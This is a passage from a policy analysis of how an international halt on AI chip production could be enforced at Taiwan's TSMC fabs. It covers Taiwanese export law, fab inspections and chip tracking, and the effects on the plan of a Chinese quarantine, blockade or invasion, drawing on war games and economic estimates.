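The nuclear arrangement has lasted for more than fifty years partly because Beijing does not want Taiwan to have nuclear weapons. The White House noted that Taiwan's nuclear authorities had working relations with their mainland counterparts on reactor safety. The halt that Scher and colleagues drafted would have given China a similar interest in inspections, since inspectors at TSMC would also have assured Beijing that no chips were going to secret American projects.

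If China stays out of the halt, the inspectors in Taiwan's factories will be there to keep chips away from Chinese buyers. Beijing would see foreign officials enforcing an embargo against China on what it considers Chinese soil.

The legal form would still work if China did not join. None of the documents needs China's consent, and outside the agreement China would not have the veto that the draft gives it. Taipei would also no longer have to consider letting Chinese officials into its most valuable factories.

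Beijing would not stay tolerant, and it could retaliate against Taiwan by means well short of war. In April 2026, China introduced rules that let it retaliate against countries that block its access to important products. An economist at the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taipei warned that Taiwanese engineers living in Shanghai and other Chinese cities could face prosecution or be unable to leave, according to 蕃新聞's *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制 伺服器供應鏈啟動合規評估* (2026). Beijing could also put pressure on TSMC's factories in Nanjing and Shanghai.

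The coalition would also lack an inspectorate with the IAEA's standing. Nearly every country, including China, belongs to the IAEA, so its staff in Taiwan do not look like American agents. The staff of a new body led by the United States would look like American agents unless inspectors from many other countries did much of the work.

### What Taiwanese law already covers

Taiwanese prosecutors need a law to act under when inspectors report a missing chip. The main one is the Foreign Trade Act, whose Article 13 requires permits for exports of "strategic high-tech commodities". In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of entities that exporters need a permit to supply. The economy ministry published an updated list a year later, according to TechNews' *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制，經濟部積極回應並更新實體清單* (2026).

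A list of named companies does not restrict buyers who are not on it. For China as a whole, Taiwan restricts only 12 categories of chipmaking equipment and no chips, according to 許's public television report *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國* (2026). American law has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but in June 2026 Taiwan still did not treat unauthorised exports as a crime, according to the Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026).

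In October the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its list of controlled goods. Smugglers would then face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported that officials had been considering controls on sales to all customers in China. In early December the ministry was still reviewing the expansion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*.

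Some Taiwanese legislators want a new Article 13-2 that would name the controlled chips and equipment, raise the penalties, confiscate illegal profits and cover shipments through third countries. At a hearing on 2 November, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University replied that the ministry could instead announce a longer list under the existing act. An announcement is quicker, which would matter in the first weeks of a halt. But a later minister could withdraw it just as quickly, so a coalition should want the new article as well.

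A harder question is how closely Taiwan should follow American law. According to Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*, the ministry plans to match the US Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which Washington claims control over certain goods made abroad with American technology. A researcher quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) advised Taiwan to review older American listings for gaps in its own controls rather than automatically adopt every listing.

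A halt would need Taiwan to account for every AI chip, whoever bought it, so copying American rules would not be enough. A Taiwanese law that followed American policy exactly would have allowed the H200 sales that Washington offered licences for. And the October plan is aimed at exports to China, while smugglers usually send chips through other countries.

### Controls inside the fab

To make a chip, a foundry needs the customer's layout, which it turns into masks, the stencils that carry the pattern for each layer. The coalition could require approval of every AI design before TSMC orders its masks. Inspectors should rarely mistake an AI processor for a phone chip. Scher and colleagues point out that today's AI chips can be recognized by their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in running a neural network. Most of TSMC's other business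 could therefore continue with little interference.

The next control is a count of every processor the factory makes, including the failures, because nobody knows in advance how many on a wafer will work. Suppose a plant starts 10,000 wafers a month, each with room for about 60 processors the size of an H100, or about 600,000 in total. If the recorded yield is wrong by five percentage points, the count of working processors is off by 30,000 a month, or 360,000 a year. That is three quarters of Epoch AI's estimate for all the smuggling into China in 2025. The draft therefore treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction.

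Tracking then has to follow each processor to a declared data centre. Under the draft, members would give at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and the coalition's technical staff would have to approve the transfer and could watch it. Scher and colleagues compare this with a 1987 missile treaty, which let American and Soviet inspectors stand at the gates of former missile factories for 13 years and weigh or x-ray the vehicles that came out. A processor a few centimetres across is much harder to spot at a gate than a missile, so chip inspectors would need access to the production line or reliable counts from it.

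TSMC would resist inspections of its fabs, since its manufacturing recipes are its main advantage over Intel and Samsung. The US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025, so Taipei would have reason to worry especially about American inspectors. It could ask for inspectors from countries without a competing foundry, or for sealed cameras and counters that report only totals. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. Nobody has yet shown that such equipment could count dies in a working fab without exposing how the fab makes them.

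If applied strictly, the draft could disrupt production at the start, because it would halt AI chip production at any factory that inspectors can't yet monitor. TSMC's wafers take about three months to finish, so the coalition would have to decide what to do with those already on the line. The sensible course is to let TSMC finish them and store the processors under seal, because Taiwan would lose three months' output if they were scrapped.

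### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

TSMC already had checks on its customers, and they failed. Washington barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei in 2020. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC notified the American authorities and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese design company whose order appeared to match the die. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, but Washington added it to the US trade blacklist in January 2025.

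Huawei had already stockpiled TSMC dies by the time someone outside the supply chain discovered what had happened. TSMC had checked its customer, which was on no blacklist, but nobody had tracked the dies to the machines they went into.

American officials responded with a new rule. Since early 2025, foundries have had to presume that a chip made at 16 nanometres or below with at least 30 billion transistors is a restricted AI chip, unless an approved designer or packaging company vouches for it. This is an improvement because foundries rely less on what the customer says about the design, though they still have to trust the company that vouches for the chip.

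The halt's design approval might have caught the case if the reviewers had compared the order with Huawei's known processors. Its chip tracking almost certainly would have, because millions of large dies would have left TSMC without a single matching server in a declared data centre. The coalition should therefore spend more effort on tracking chips than on investigating buyers.

Tracking also has to continue after the chips are built into servers. Prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung have charged eight people over the diversion of Supermicro's AI servers to China. In that case the goods were diverted as complete machines, long after the foundry had made the chips.

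### Capping, redirecting or stopping production

Once the inspectors are in place, the coalition has to decide how many AI chips Taiwan may make. Article VI of the draft lets the Executive Council cap yearly production at the level needed to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth for approved uses.

By a rough calculation, a cap that allowed only for replacement would cut AI chip output by about 70 percent from the 2025 level, and by more from today's. If the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 last five years, the world needs 4 million a year to replace them. The total stock tripled in 2025, so factories delivered around 13 million that year.

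The coalition could also redirect the factories to other products. TSMC's AI processors share manufacturing processes with phone and laptop chips, so a switch would keep engineers employed and expensive machines in use. But phone companies don't need nearly that many extra chips and would pay less for them. TSMC's advanced packaging lines would be harder to redirect, since few other products need them. A redirected fab could return to AI processors within months. This would help the coalition if it had to respond to a Chinese project, but it would also make it easier for a member to abandon the halt.

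A ban on all new AI chips is the simplest rule to check, though inspectors would still have to confirm that the fabs were making something else. Scher and colleagues mention such a ban as a fallback in case tracking proves unworkable. If China stays out, its factories will go on making AI chips while the coalition's existing chips wear out, and the coalition will gradually lose its hardware advantage.

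A cap therefore looks like the best choice as long as China stays out, with the spare capacity redirected to where there is demand. A temporary stop would make sense if inspectors lost track of a large number of chips. If the United States were the only member of the Executive Council, it alone would set the cap and so decide how much Taiwan's largest company may produce. The draft allows the council to invite other parties to join its debates but not to vote, and Taiwan would surely want more than that.

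### What Taiwan would lose, and what it could ask for

TSMC had sales of about $122 billion in 2025. The company told investors that AI processors brought in a high-teens percentage of that, so more than $20 billion a year was already at stake, and demand has grown a great deal since. Server makers would lose business too. Gigabyte, which does 20 to 25 percent of its server business in Southeast Asia, has already paused some orders for the region while it waits for licences under the new American rules. Taiwan's leaders have been uneasy about restricting an industry that has given the island the world's fifth-largest stock market, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026).

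Two other provisions of the draft could hurt Taiwan more than the cap. One requires authorisation for sales to non-members of any chip made on a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, including chips unrelated to AI. That would cover a large share of the chips in phones, cars and household electronics. Chips and electronic components make up more than 80 percent of Taiwan's exports to China, 蕃新聞 reports, so the coalition should give blanket permission for ordinary chips.

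The other provision restricts research into better ways of making AI chips. TSMC stays ahead by introducing a new manufacturing process every two or three years. If TSMC had to stop, SMIC would still be free to catch up. The coalition could allow research on processes for phone chips, but the same processes would make better AI processors, so any exemption would weaken the halt.

Taiwan has reason to ask for a lot in return for joining a halt. It already gets something for tighter export controls. Kung linked the October plan to promises in this year's trade agreement with Washington, which lowered American tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15 percent in exchange for investment in the United States and other concessions. Taiwan would lose far more from a halt, and tariff relief would hardly make up for it. Taipei could reasonably ask for compensation for lost sales, a real say over the cap and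 help against Chinese economic retaliation. Above all, it would want a firmer American commitment to defend the island, because joining would create a new quarrel with Beijing and might weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield", the protection it hopes to get from the world's need for its chips.

*Maybe especially focus on persuading Taiwanese govt and public about AI pause*, a post from April 2026, argues that Taiwan could restrict or even close TSMC's factories itself if its politicians, business leaders or voters came to believe that superintelligence was too dangerous to build. They could do this by an ordinary political decision or a referendum. The post argues that Taiwan has at least some time to decide what happens to TSMC, because it has an elected government and its own military. Most writing about a halt treats the factories as something for Washington and Beijing to settle. The post also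 warns that arguments written for Americans may not persuade people in Taiwan.

Taiwan's government has the means to bring the factories under the halt. Besides its power to make export law, it owns about 6 percent of TSMC through its National Development Fund and has a seat on the board. It also faces some public pressure for tighter controls. A civic group, the Economic Democracy Union, held three press conferences in the first half of 2026 to demand that the economics ministry close the gaps in the Foreign Trade Act, and a legislator from the ruling party promised an amendment, according to 李 (2026), in *綠委偕民團再批經部未處理晶片走私制度漏洞 鍾佳濱：將提案修《貿易法》*. But these campaigners are worried about smuggling to China. Their support for keeping chips from Beijing would help a coalition with its embargo, but accepting a limit on what TSMC may sell to Americans would be a much bigger step.

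## Testing the plan against a blockade or invasion of Taiwan

Inspectors inside TSMC's fabs can help a halt only while the fabs run and the coalition decides where the chips go. China could end either condition by imposing its own customs rules on Taiwan's exports, closing the island's ports and airspace, or invading. An invasion might wreck the fabs or let China capture them in working order.

Chip companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to 2025, and about 2 million of them are in China. If factories deliver as many in 2026 as in 2025, which is probably an underestimate, China will end the year with about 3.5 million and the rest of the world with about 30 million. For simplicity, we can treat all 30 million as the coalition's. If chips last five years, the coalition would need 6 million new ones a year to maintain its stock, and almost all of them would come from Taiwan.

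### A quarantine

In a quarantine, the Chinese coast guard and customs service would control traffic to and from Taiwan without stopping it. Scott Swift, a retired admiral who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, said at *Report Launch* (2025), an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that a quarantine, unlike a blockade, is not an act of war. Beijing could present a quarantine as police work inside its own country, and Swift mentioned breaches of Chinese law on making or exporting chips as a possible pretext.

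*Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise at RAND, an American research institute, that begins with Chinese forces inspecting all cargo to and from Taiwan. Most trade continues as before, but Beijing forbids Taiwan to sell high-end chips to the United States.

Such a quarantine need not reduce chip output, because gas and chemicals would still arrive, but Beijing would change who gets the chips. Most chips leave Taiwan by air, so Beijing would have to control flights as well as ships. In a February 2026 report reprinted by Insurance Journal (2026), Bloomberg Economics expects China to make planes bound for the island declare their cargo or stop in China first. If Beijing applied the same rule to departing planes, its officials could keep some of the chips. A tenth of the coalition's 6 million H100-equivalents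 a year would be 600,000, slightly more than Huawei gets in 2026 from chips with SMIC dies.

The coalition could respond by stopping AI chip production in Taiwan while letting phone and car chip production continue. If it only needs to replace worn-out AI chips, it can miss a year of deliveries without much harm. In one of the RAND scenarios, Taipei goes further and stops exporting high-end chips to everyone. Beijing then cuts off almost all of the island's fuel imports, and output of all chips falls to zero. The organisers scripted the fuel cut, so it isn't a prediction, but it illustrates how Beijing could shut the fabs without firing at them.

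A small diversion of chips would be harder to notice than a quarantine, which shipping companies and airlines would know about within hours. The diversion would probably show up first in the coalition's own records, as processors that left the fab but never reached a declared data centre.

A quarantine might also end quickly. *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses two scenarios to study the costs to China. In the milder one, clashes kill dozens of Chinese and Taiwanese service members, but American warships escort merchant vessels through without incident, and both sides back down after several weeks. The study assumed all of this from the start, so it provides little evidence of how likely such an ending is.

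### A blockade, and eleven days of gas

A blockade would close Taiwan's ports and airspace by military force, so chips could not leave and fuel for power stations could not arrive. Taiwan imports around 96 percent of its energy, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026). About half its electricity comes from liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is chilled so tankers can carry it. LNG is hard to store, and Taiwan keeps only an 11-day reserve, rising to 14 days from 2027. It has 140 days of crude oil, according to Yeh's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge*, but oil generates little of its electricity.

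CSIS's *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025) estimates that if nothing got through a blockade, Taiwan would run out of natural gas in about 10 days, coal in 7 weeks and oil in 20 weeks. At the report's launch event, CSIS said electricity production would fall to 20 percent of its normal level by week nine, enough only for emergency services.

TSMC used about 8 percent of Taiwan's electricity in 2024. Once the gas ran out, it would need about a sixth of the remaining supply, and by week nine about 40 percent. Oxford Economics' *Silicon's Achilles heel is energy supply* (2026) expects chip factories to be spared power cuts at first, because Taiwan's authorities have usually put strategic industries ahead of households and less valuable manufacturers when power ran short. The fabs might therefore have enough electricity to run for six to eight weeks. But keeping them running would mean blacking out homes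 to make chips that Taiwan couldn't export, so the government seems more likely to stop production within the first few weeks and reserve just enough power to protect the machines.

China might be able to disrupt Taiwan's supply of liquefied natural gas (LNG) without stopping the tankers. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), which ran an exercise on an energy siege of Taiwan, warns that Beijing is infiltrating the supply chains for energy technology and targeting the logistics of LNG terminals, so a cyberattack could interrupt unloading.

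### What the Hormuz closure tested

Taiwan's gas supply faced a real test in 2026. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February, and most shipping stopped in the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Taiwan had bought 34 percent of its liquefied natural gas from Qatar in 2025, enough for about 16 percent of its electricity, according to *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026). Qatar also lost 17 percent of its export capacity to strikes on its Ras Laffan gas complex, and repairs could take three to five years.

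Taiwan avoided shortages. Its state importer, CPC, bought replacement cargoes from the United States, Australia and elsewhere, including some originally meant for Japan and South Korea. By May the government had secured enough gas through September, and it said electricity and oil had not run short, Bloomberg reported. In late July the conflict spread to the Red Sea and Taiwan brought forward its winter planning, but supply remained stable, according to *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (Chuang, 2026). But the state power company, Taipower, expected to spend over NT$120 billion ($3.8 billion) more on fuel in 2026, according to *Fuel costs estimated to increase over NT$120 billion in 2026* (Focus Taiwan, 2026).

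TSMC could easily afford more expensive electricity. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) puts TSMC's 2024 electricity bill at about $3 billion, less than 3 percent of its revenue, and estimates that electricity prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten chip production.

During the Hormuz closure, Taiwan had to find and pay for other gas, but tankers kept arriving, so the closure didn't test its 11-day reserve. Taiwan plans to raise the American share of its LNG from about 10 percent to between 15 and 20 percent by 2029. That would protect it from another Gulf war, but it wouldn't help in a blockade by the Chinese navy, which would affect tankers wherever their gas came from.

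Nuclear power would help more, since a reactor can run for over a year on one load of fuel. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. In March 2026 Taipower applied to renew the licence of the Maanshan plant. Industry sources told Simorre that a restart would take several months to a year and a half. Maanshan's two reactors could generate about three fifths of the electricity TSMC used in 2024.

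### Chemicals, spare parts and engineers

The Hormuz closure also cut off helium, which fabs use to cool wafers and find leaks. Helium has no large-scale substitute, and Taiwan got about 86 percent of its supply from Qatar in 2025. TSMC had built up its helium recycling after earlier shortages and told Simorre that it saw no significant impact. Smaller Taiwanese chipmakers, many without recycling equipment, had longer delays and much higher costs.

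Recycling helium would be even more useful in a blockade. TSMC can recover up to 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses. A fab that recovers 80 percent needs a fifth as much new gas, so a stock that would last one month without recycling lasts five months, or ten if the fab recovers 90 percent.

Most other supplies don't stretch like that. Fabs use up light-sensitive coatings, mostly from Japan, and very pure acids. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that Taiwan's supply of sulphur, a by-product of oil and gas refining, was also exposed to the Hormuz closure. Lithography machines need replacement parts and regular servicing by their makers' engineers. A single missing chemical can stop a whole production line, so output would end when the first essential item ran out, however much TSMC had of everything else.

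TSMC also needs its engineers to come to work, and Bloomberg Economics notes that they may be reluctant to during a siege. Some would have families to look after in cities without reliable power.

If the fabs survived the blockade, Bloomberg Economics estimates that it could still take months for idle ones to resume exports. When a winter storm cut the power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, Samsung needed about six weeks to get back to near-normal production, even with all its suppliers and staff available. Once a fab is running again, TSMC needs about three months to process a new wafer. A blockade long enough to stop the fabs would therefore deprive the coalition of new AI chips for as long as it lasted and for at least four or five months afterward, or longer if the shutdown damaged machines.

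Outsiders could follow most of this. Ship-tracking data would show tankers turning away, satellite images would show cities going dark, and TSMC's monthly sales figures would drop. Chip buyers outside Taiwan would use up their inventories within weeks, according to Bloomberg Economics.

### The blockade war games

Cancian reports that CSIS ran 26 war games set in 2028 to test whether anyone could keep Taiwan supplied. Most simulated up to 20 weeks. China could use its coast guard to board ships, attack with submarines and mines, use missiles and aircraft at sea, or wage a wider war. Taiwan could defend only its own waters or go further out. The United States could stay away, fight near Taiwan or strike the Chinese mainland. The organisers fixed how far each side would go in 21 games and let the players decide in the other five.

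In the CSIS war games, Taiwan's forces could beat a coast guard operation on their own, but not submarines and mines, which sank 40 percent of inbound ships even when the United States sent ammunition. When American forces joined, convoys usually kept the island supplied, often with heavy losses. In one game, electricity fell to 35 percent of the peacetime level before recovering fully by week 20. The United States and Taiwan lost over a hundred merchant ships, along with hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships. Two of the five free games ended with American missiles hitting mainland China and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan.

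The shortage of gas tankers was a particular weakness. CSIS assumed that only two LNG tankers would be Taiwanese-owned and Taiwanese-flagged in 2028, and it recommends that Taiwan and the United States put more under contract. According to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025), most commercial ships would refuse to run a blockade, so their cargo would have to be moved to other ships in Japan.

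The games measured electricity and cargo but not chip production. Even in the game that ended with full power, the fabs would probably have lost several months of production. CSIS found that an airlift could bring in only a small fraction of what Taiwan needs, but a few successful flights would be enough to fly out the AI chips already made. A packaged processor weighs well under a kilogram, so about ten large cargo planes could carry a million.

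### An invasion that wrecks the fabs

A failed blockade might not lead to an invasion. Eric Heginbotham, who worked on the CSIS games, told FlightGlobal that China probably has the forces for a blockade or an invasion but not both, because in either one it would lose ships and aircraft it needed for the other. A blockade would also give Taiwan's allies weeks to prepare. Planners should therefore assume that an invasion could come with little warning, while the fabs are running normally.

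CSIS had already run an invasion game 24 times (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023, *Wargaming a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan*). Teams of experts played China, Taiwan, Japan and the United States in a war set in 2026, and each turn covered three and a half days, according to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*. Most games covered three to four weeks of simulated time. The invasion usually failed if Taiwan resisted, the United States joined in quickly and Japan let American forces use bases in Japan, but every side had heavy losses. In the major war that Greitens and colleagues assume, China withdraws after several months, with 100,000 military deaths and other losses, and Taiwan has about 50,000 military and 50,000 civilian casualties.

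Even a failed invasion could destroy the fabs. Bloomberg Economics points out that many military targets in Taiwan are close to economic centres, so even precise strikes could damage the fabs. Attackers could also stop production by cutting power, water or communications. Any invasion with serious fighting would probably bring AI chip output to zero within days. Satellites would soon show damage to buildings and power lines, but it could take much longer to learn whether the machines inside still worked.

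Martin and colleagues say the United States and its allies would need two to five years to build enough capacity to replace Taiwan's output, on optimistic assumptions about machines, permits and workers. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that replacing it would take at least three years and $350 billion. CNAS gives two to four years, but that is the time to build new factories in normal conditions. After a war, every chipmaker would want the same equipment at once, and ASML makes only about 50 EUV machines a year, so five years seems more realistic than two for replacing everything.

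A halted coalition would need to replace much less. By Epoch's conversion, one of Nvidia's B200 chips equals 2.5 H100s, and it contains two large dies. If a wafer has room for 60 such dies and 48 of them work, it yields

48 × 1.25 = 60 H100-equivalents.

The 6 million AI chips the coalition needs each year would take 100,000 wafers, or about 8,300 a month, which is less than one large fab can process. The coalition might have that capacity in two or three years if governments gave AI chips priority over phones, though it would also need advanced packaging and memory. If Taiwan stayed free, repairing a damaged fab there could be faster, because the engineers would already be there.

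### The $10.6 trillion estimate

In a report published on 10 February 2026, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion over one year, or 9.6 percent of the world's yearly output. News reports often cite this figure. Its 2024 estimate was about $10 trillion.

The report adds up damage from lost chips, lost trade and falling financial markets. It assumes that a war removes Taiwan's output, which is 62 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips and 31 percent for less advanced ones. China also stops exporting its own chips, which removes another 32 percent of capacity for older types. Production outside China then falls by 75 percent for advanced electronics and by 65 percent for other industries that use chips. Trade between the United States and China stops. On these assumptions, China's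 economy shrinks by 11 percent and America's by 6.6 percent. South Korea's shrinks by 23 percent, including 15.5 points from the chip shortage, according to Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*. Bloomberg Economics assumed a 40 percent loss for Taiwan, based on other modern wars.

A year-long blockade would cost the world 5.3 percent of its output, or about $5.9 trillion at the same rate. China would lose 8.9 percent and the United States 3.2 percent. Bloomberg Economics chose a full year to make its scenarios comparable and expects a real blockade to end much sooner.

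The true cost could be much higher or lower than the estimate. Chip stockpiles would reduce it. If every factory that depends on chips had to stop, a war would cost more than 15 percent of world output. The estimate leaves out Chinese export bans on critical minerals and assumes that neither side uses nuclear weapons or attacks the other's homeland.

A halt would change some of these losses. Bloomberg Economics warns that a war could crash markets where investors have bet heavily on AI, but a halt would already have ended many of those bets. Carmakers and phone companies would suffer just as much. The 62 percent figure is far too low for the coalition's AI processors, nearly all of which come from TSMC.

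### Who gains if China captures the fabs

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that an invasion of Taiwan could give China the lead in AI. The West's advantage, they write, depends on chips that come only from Taiwan, while China invests as much in its own chip industry every year as the whole CHIPS Act, the 2022 American law that set aside about $50 billion for chipmaking. They conclude that an invasion would hurt the West's AI much more than China's, and that the West's chip advantage could pass to China.

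Their argument does not depend on the captured fabs working. It requires only that the West's supply stops while China's continues. China would immediately take the lead in new chips per year, but overtaking the coalition in total chips would take years, because the coalition would still have its 30 million.

China would lose supply too. About half the computing power it adds in 2026 depends on Taiwan. Its own factories use foreign machines and chemicals, which the coalition would surely cut off in a war. Bloomberg Economics expects Chinese manufacturers to face a 30 percent shortage of chips. This objection is fair, but an effective embargo would weaken it, because China would already be getting nothing from Taiwan.

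The bigger dispute is over whether China could run captured fabs. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave them inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, parts and software. The other scenario in the RAND exercise gives this view some support. In it, Taiwan agrees to unify with China without a war, and production continues uninterrupted. Skilled workers then emigrate, agreements to share Western technology collapse, and analysts begin to doubt that the fabs can maintain their output.

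Probably not all of TSMC's fabs would be "inoperable", though. Chinese engineers at SMIC already run similar machines, except for EUV, and some of SMIC's senior staff used to work for TSMC. They could strip some captured machines for parts to keep others running. TSMC's older 7-nanometre lines, which can do without EUV, would be the easiest to restart, and Huawei's earlier AI chips used that process. The newest lines would be much harder to keep running without ASML's help.

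A shortage of high-bandwidth memory would also hold China back, as it does now. China might capture Micron's plants in Taiwan, which make some of this memory, but those plants also rely on foreign equipment. If China couldn't run them, capturing processor fabs would help it little as long as South Korea and the United States kept their memory out of China.

Much would then depend on whether the coalition could keep refusing to supply the fabs. In RAND's unification scenario, Martin and colleagues found that government players wanted strong and immediate action against the new owners, while industry players saw little choice but to keep doing business with them. The exercise had no separate team playing China and excluded war, so it is weak evidence of what Beijing would do, but it suggests how much pressure a coalition would face from its own companies. A government short of chips for cars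 and hospitals might agree to send back ASML's engineers, who would also keep the AI chip lines running.

The coalition could also plan to make the fabs useless before China took them. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could disable its machines in Taiwan remotely, and in one RAND scenario Taiwan threatens to destroy its fabs if China invades. Disabling or destroying the fabs would help containment because both sides would lose them. But the coalition should not count on this, because Taiwan's government would have to give up the island's most valuable industry in the first hours of a war, perhaps before it knew whether the invasion would succeed. China might also be able to repair the fabs with enough time and parts.

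A simpler precaution is to keep AI chips from piling up in Taiwan. At 6 million H100-equivalents a year, three months' output is 1.5 million, more than two fifths of China's present stock. Many would still be unfinished wafers, but China could seize finished chips from sealed stores and put them straight into its servers. The coalition should fly finished chips out regularly and keep any reserve abroad.

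China would find it harder to hide a working captured fab than a few smuggled chips. A working fab uses a lot of electricity and water and needs a steady supply of chemicals. New Chinese chips made on TSMC's processes would be the clearest sign that a fab was running, but they might take six months or more to appear.

### Computing power after a war

The table below shows what could happen if an invasion ended the coalition's supply at the start of 2027. It assumes that every chip lasts exactly five years, that the coalition builds nothing elsewhere, and that China adds a million H100-equivalents a year from its own factories. If China captured Taiwan's fabs and ran them at full speed, they would add another 13 million a year, as many as the world's factories delivered in 2025. All figures are in millions of H100-equivalents.

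| End of year | Coalition | China, own factories only | China, captured fabs at a tenth of full speed | China, captured fabs at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2029 | 24 | 5.5 | 9 | 45 |
| 2030 | 12 | 5.5 | 11 | 58 |
| 2031 | 0 | 5 | 12 | 70 |

The coalition loses little before 2029 because it bought most of its chips in 2025 and 2026. If replacement fabs take two to five years, they might start delivering just as the old chips fail in large numbers. With only its own factories, China would not overtake the coalition until 2031, and only if the coalition had built nothing by then. If China captured Taiwan's fabs and got them fully working, it would be ahead in about two years, but it is very unlikely to get them working without foreign suppliers and memory.

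The table could be too optimistic for the coalition for two reasons. First, Epoch AI's high estimate for Huawei, 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, would put China ahead that year even if it captured no fabs. Second, the table counts only chips, not improvements in the methods for using them. The coalition starts with almost nine times as many chips as China, but if Chinese methods improved at the threefold yearly pace, they would offset that lead in two years. A coalition that had restricted its own research would need to copy those methods to stay ahead. It would face this problem even without a war, but after a war it could no longer respond by making more chips.

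A halted coalition would still lose much less at first than a racing one. If Taiwan stopped supplying chips, a racing coalition that planned to triple its 30 million chips in a year, the world's pace in 2025, would be 60 million short, and its next generation of models would be delayed. A halted coalition would be short only 6 million replacement chips. Its existing AI services could continue, and it would not be planning larger models.

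A war would damage the halt itself later, as chipmaking spread beyond Taiwan. In Taiwan, inspectors can count nearly all the coalition's new AI chips at one company, TSMC. After a war, governments would rush to build fabs in many countries, perhaps some outside the coalition, and TSMC's engineers would take their skills abroad. The coalition would have to set up inspections in each new fab, and it could no longer offer or withhold Taiwanese chips to win over hesitant governments.

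It would also gradually lose the ability to resume development if China came near superintelligence. In the first two years, it could still give an emergency project a tenth of its stock, or 3 million H100-equivalents. At 40 percent utilization, those chips could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 10 days. By 2030 it would have far fewer chips, many of them close to failure, unless new fabs had opened.

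The final table compares the four cases, starting from the end of 2026. China's inflow of about 1 million a year comes from its own factories.

| Case | Coalition's stock and inflow | China's stock and inflow | Effect on containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 30 million; up to 6 million a year, less what Beijing withholds | 3.5 million; about 1 million a year, plus 600,000 if Beijing takes a tenth of Taiwan's AI chips | The embargo leaks, and Beijing gets a say in who receives chips |
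| Blockade | 30 million; almost no new chips until at least four or five months after it ends | 3.5 million; about 1 million a year or less | The embargo holds while nothing leaves, but the coalition cannot replace old chips |
| Invasion that wrecks the fabs | 30 million, falling to 24 million by the end of 2029; almost no new chips for two to five years | 3.5 million; about 1 million a year or less | China gets no Taiwanese chips, but the coalition loses its main control point and slowly loses its ability to resume |
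| Invasion that captures the fabs | The same as if the fabs were wrecked | 3.5 million, plus up to 1.5 million seized; about 1 million a year, plus anything from nothing to 13 million from captured fabs | Containment depends on denying China parts, chemicals, engineers and memory |

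## Judging what chip factories in the United States can replace

A coalition that lost Taiwan's fabs would have about three years before its AI chips began to wear out in large numbers. By then it would need another source of roughly 6 million H100-equivalents a year. The leading candidate is Phoenix, Arizona, where TSMC runs one fab and is building several more.

### TSMC's site in Arizona

TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). At the ceremony President Trump put the company's investment at $365 billion. TSMC told Reuters that the figure was still $265 billion, including the $100 billion it added in July. The US standards agency NIST says the money will pay for 12 plants, counting fabs and packaging plants.

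Only the first fab is making chips. Most of the dates below come from TSMC, but the date for the third fab's machines comes from Chen (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*.

| Plant | Process | Progress by December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Building finished in 2025, machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
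| Third fab | 2 nm and 1.6 nm | Under construction, machines due in September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | 2 nm or newer | Site preparation began by July | No date |
| Fifth fab | 2 nm or newer | Construction just begun | No date |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction | No date |

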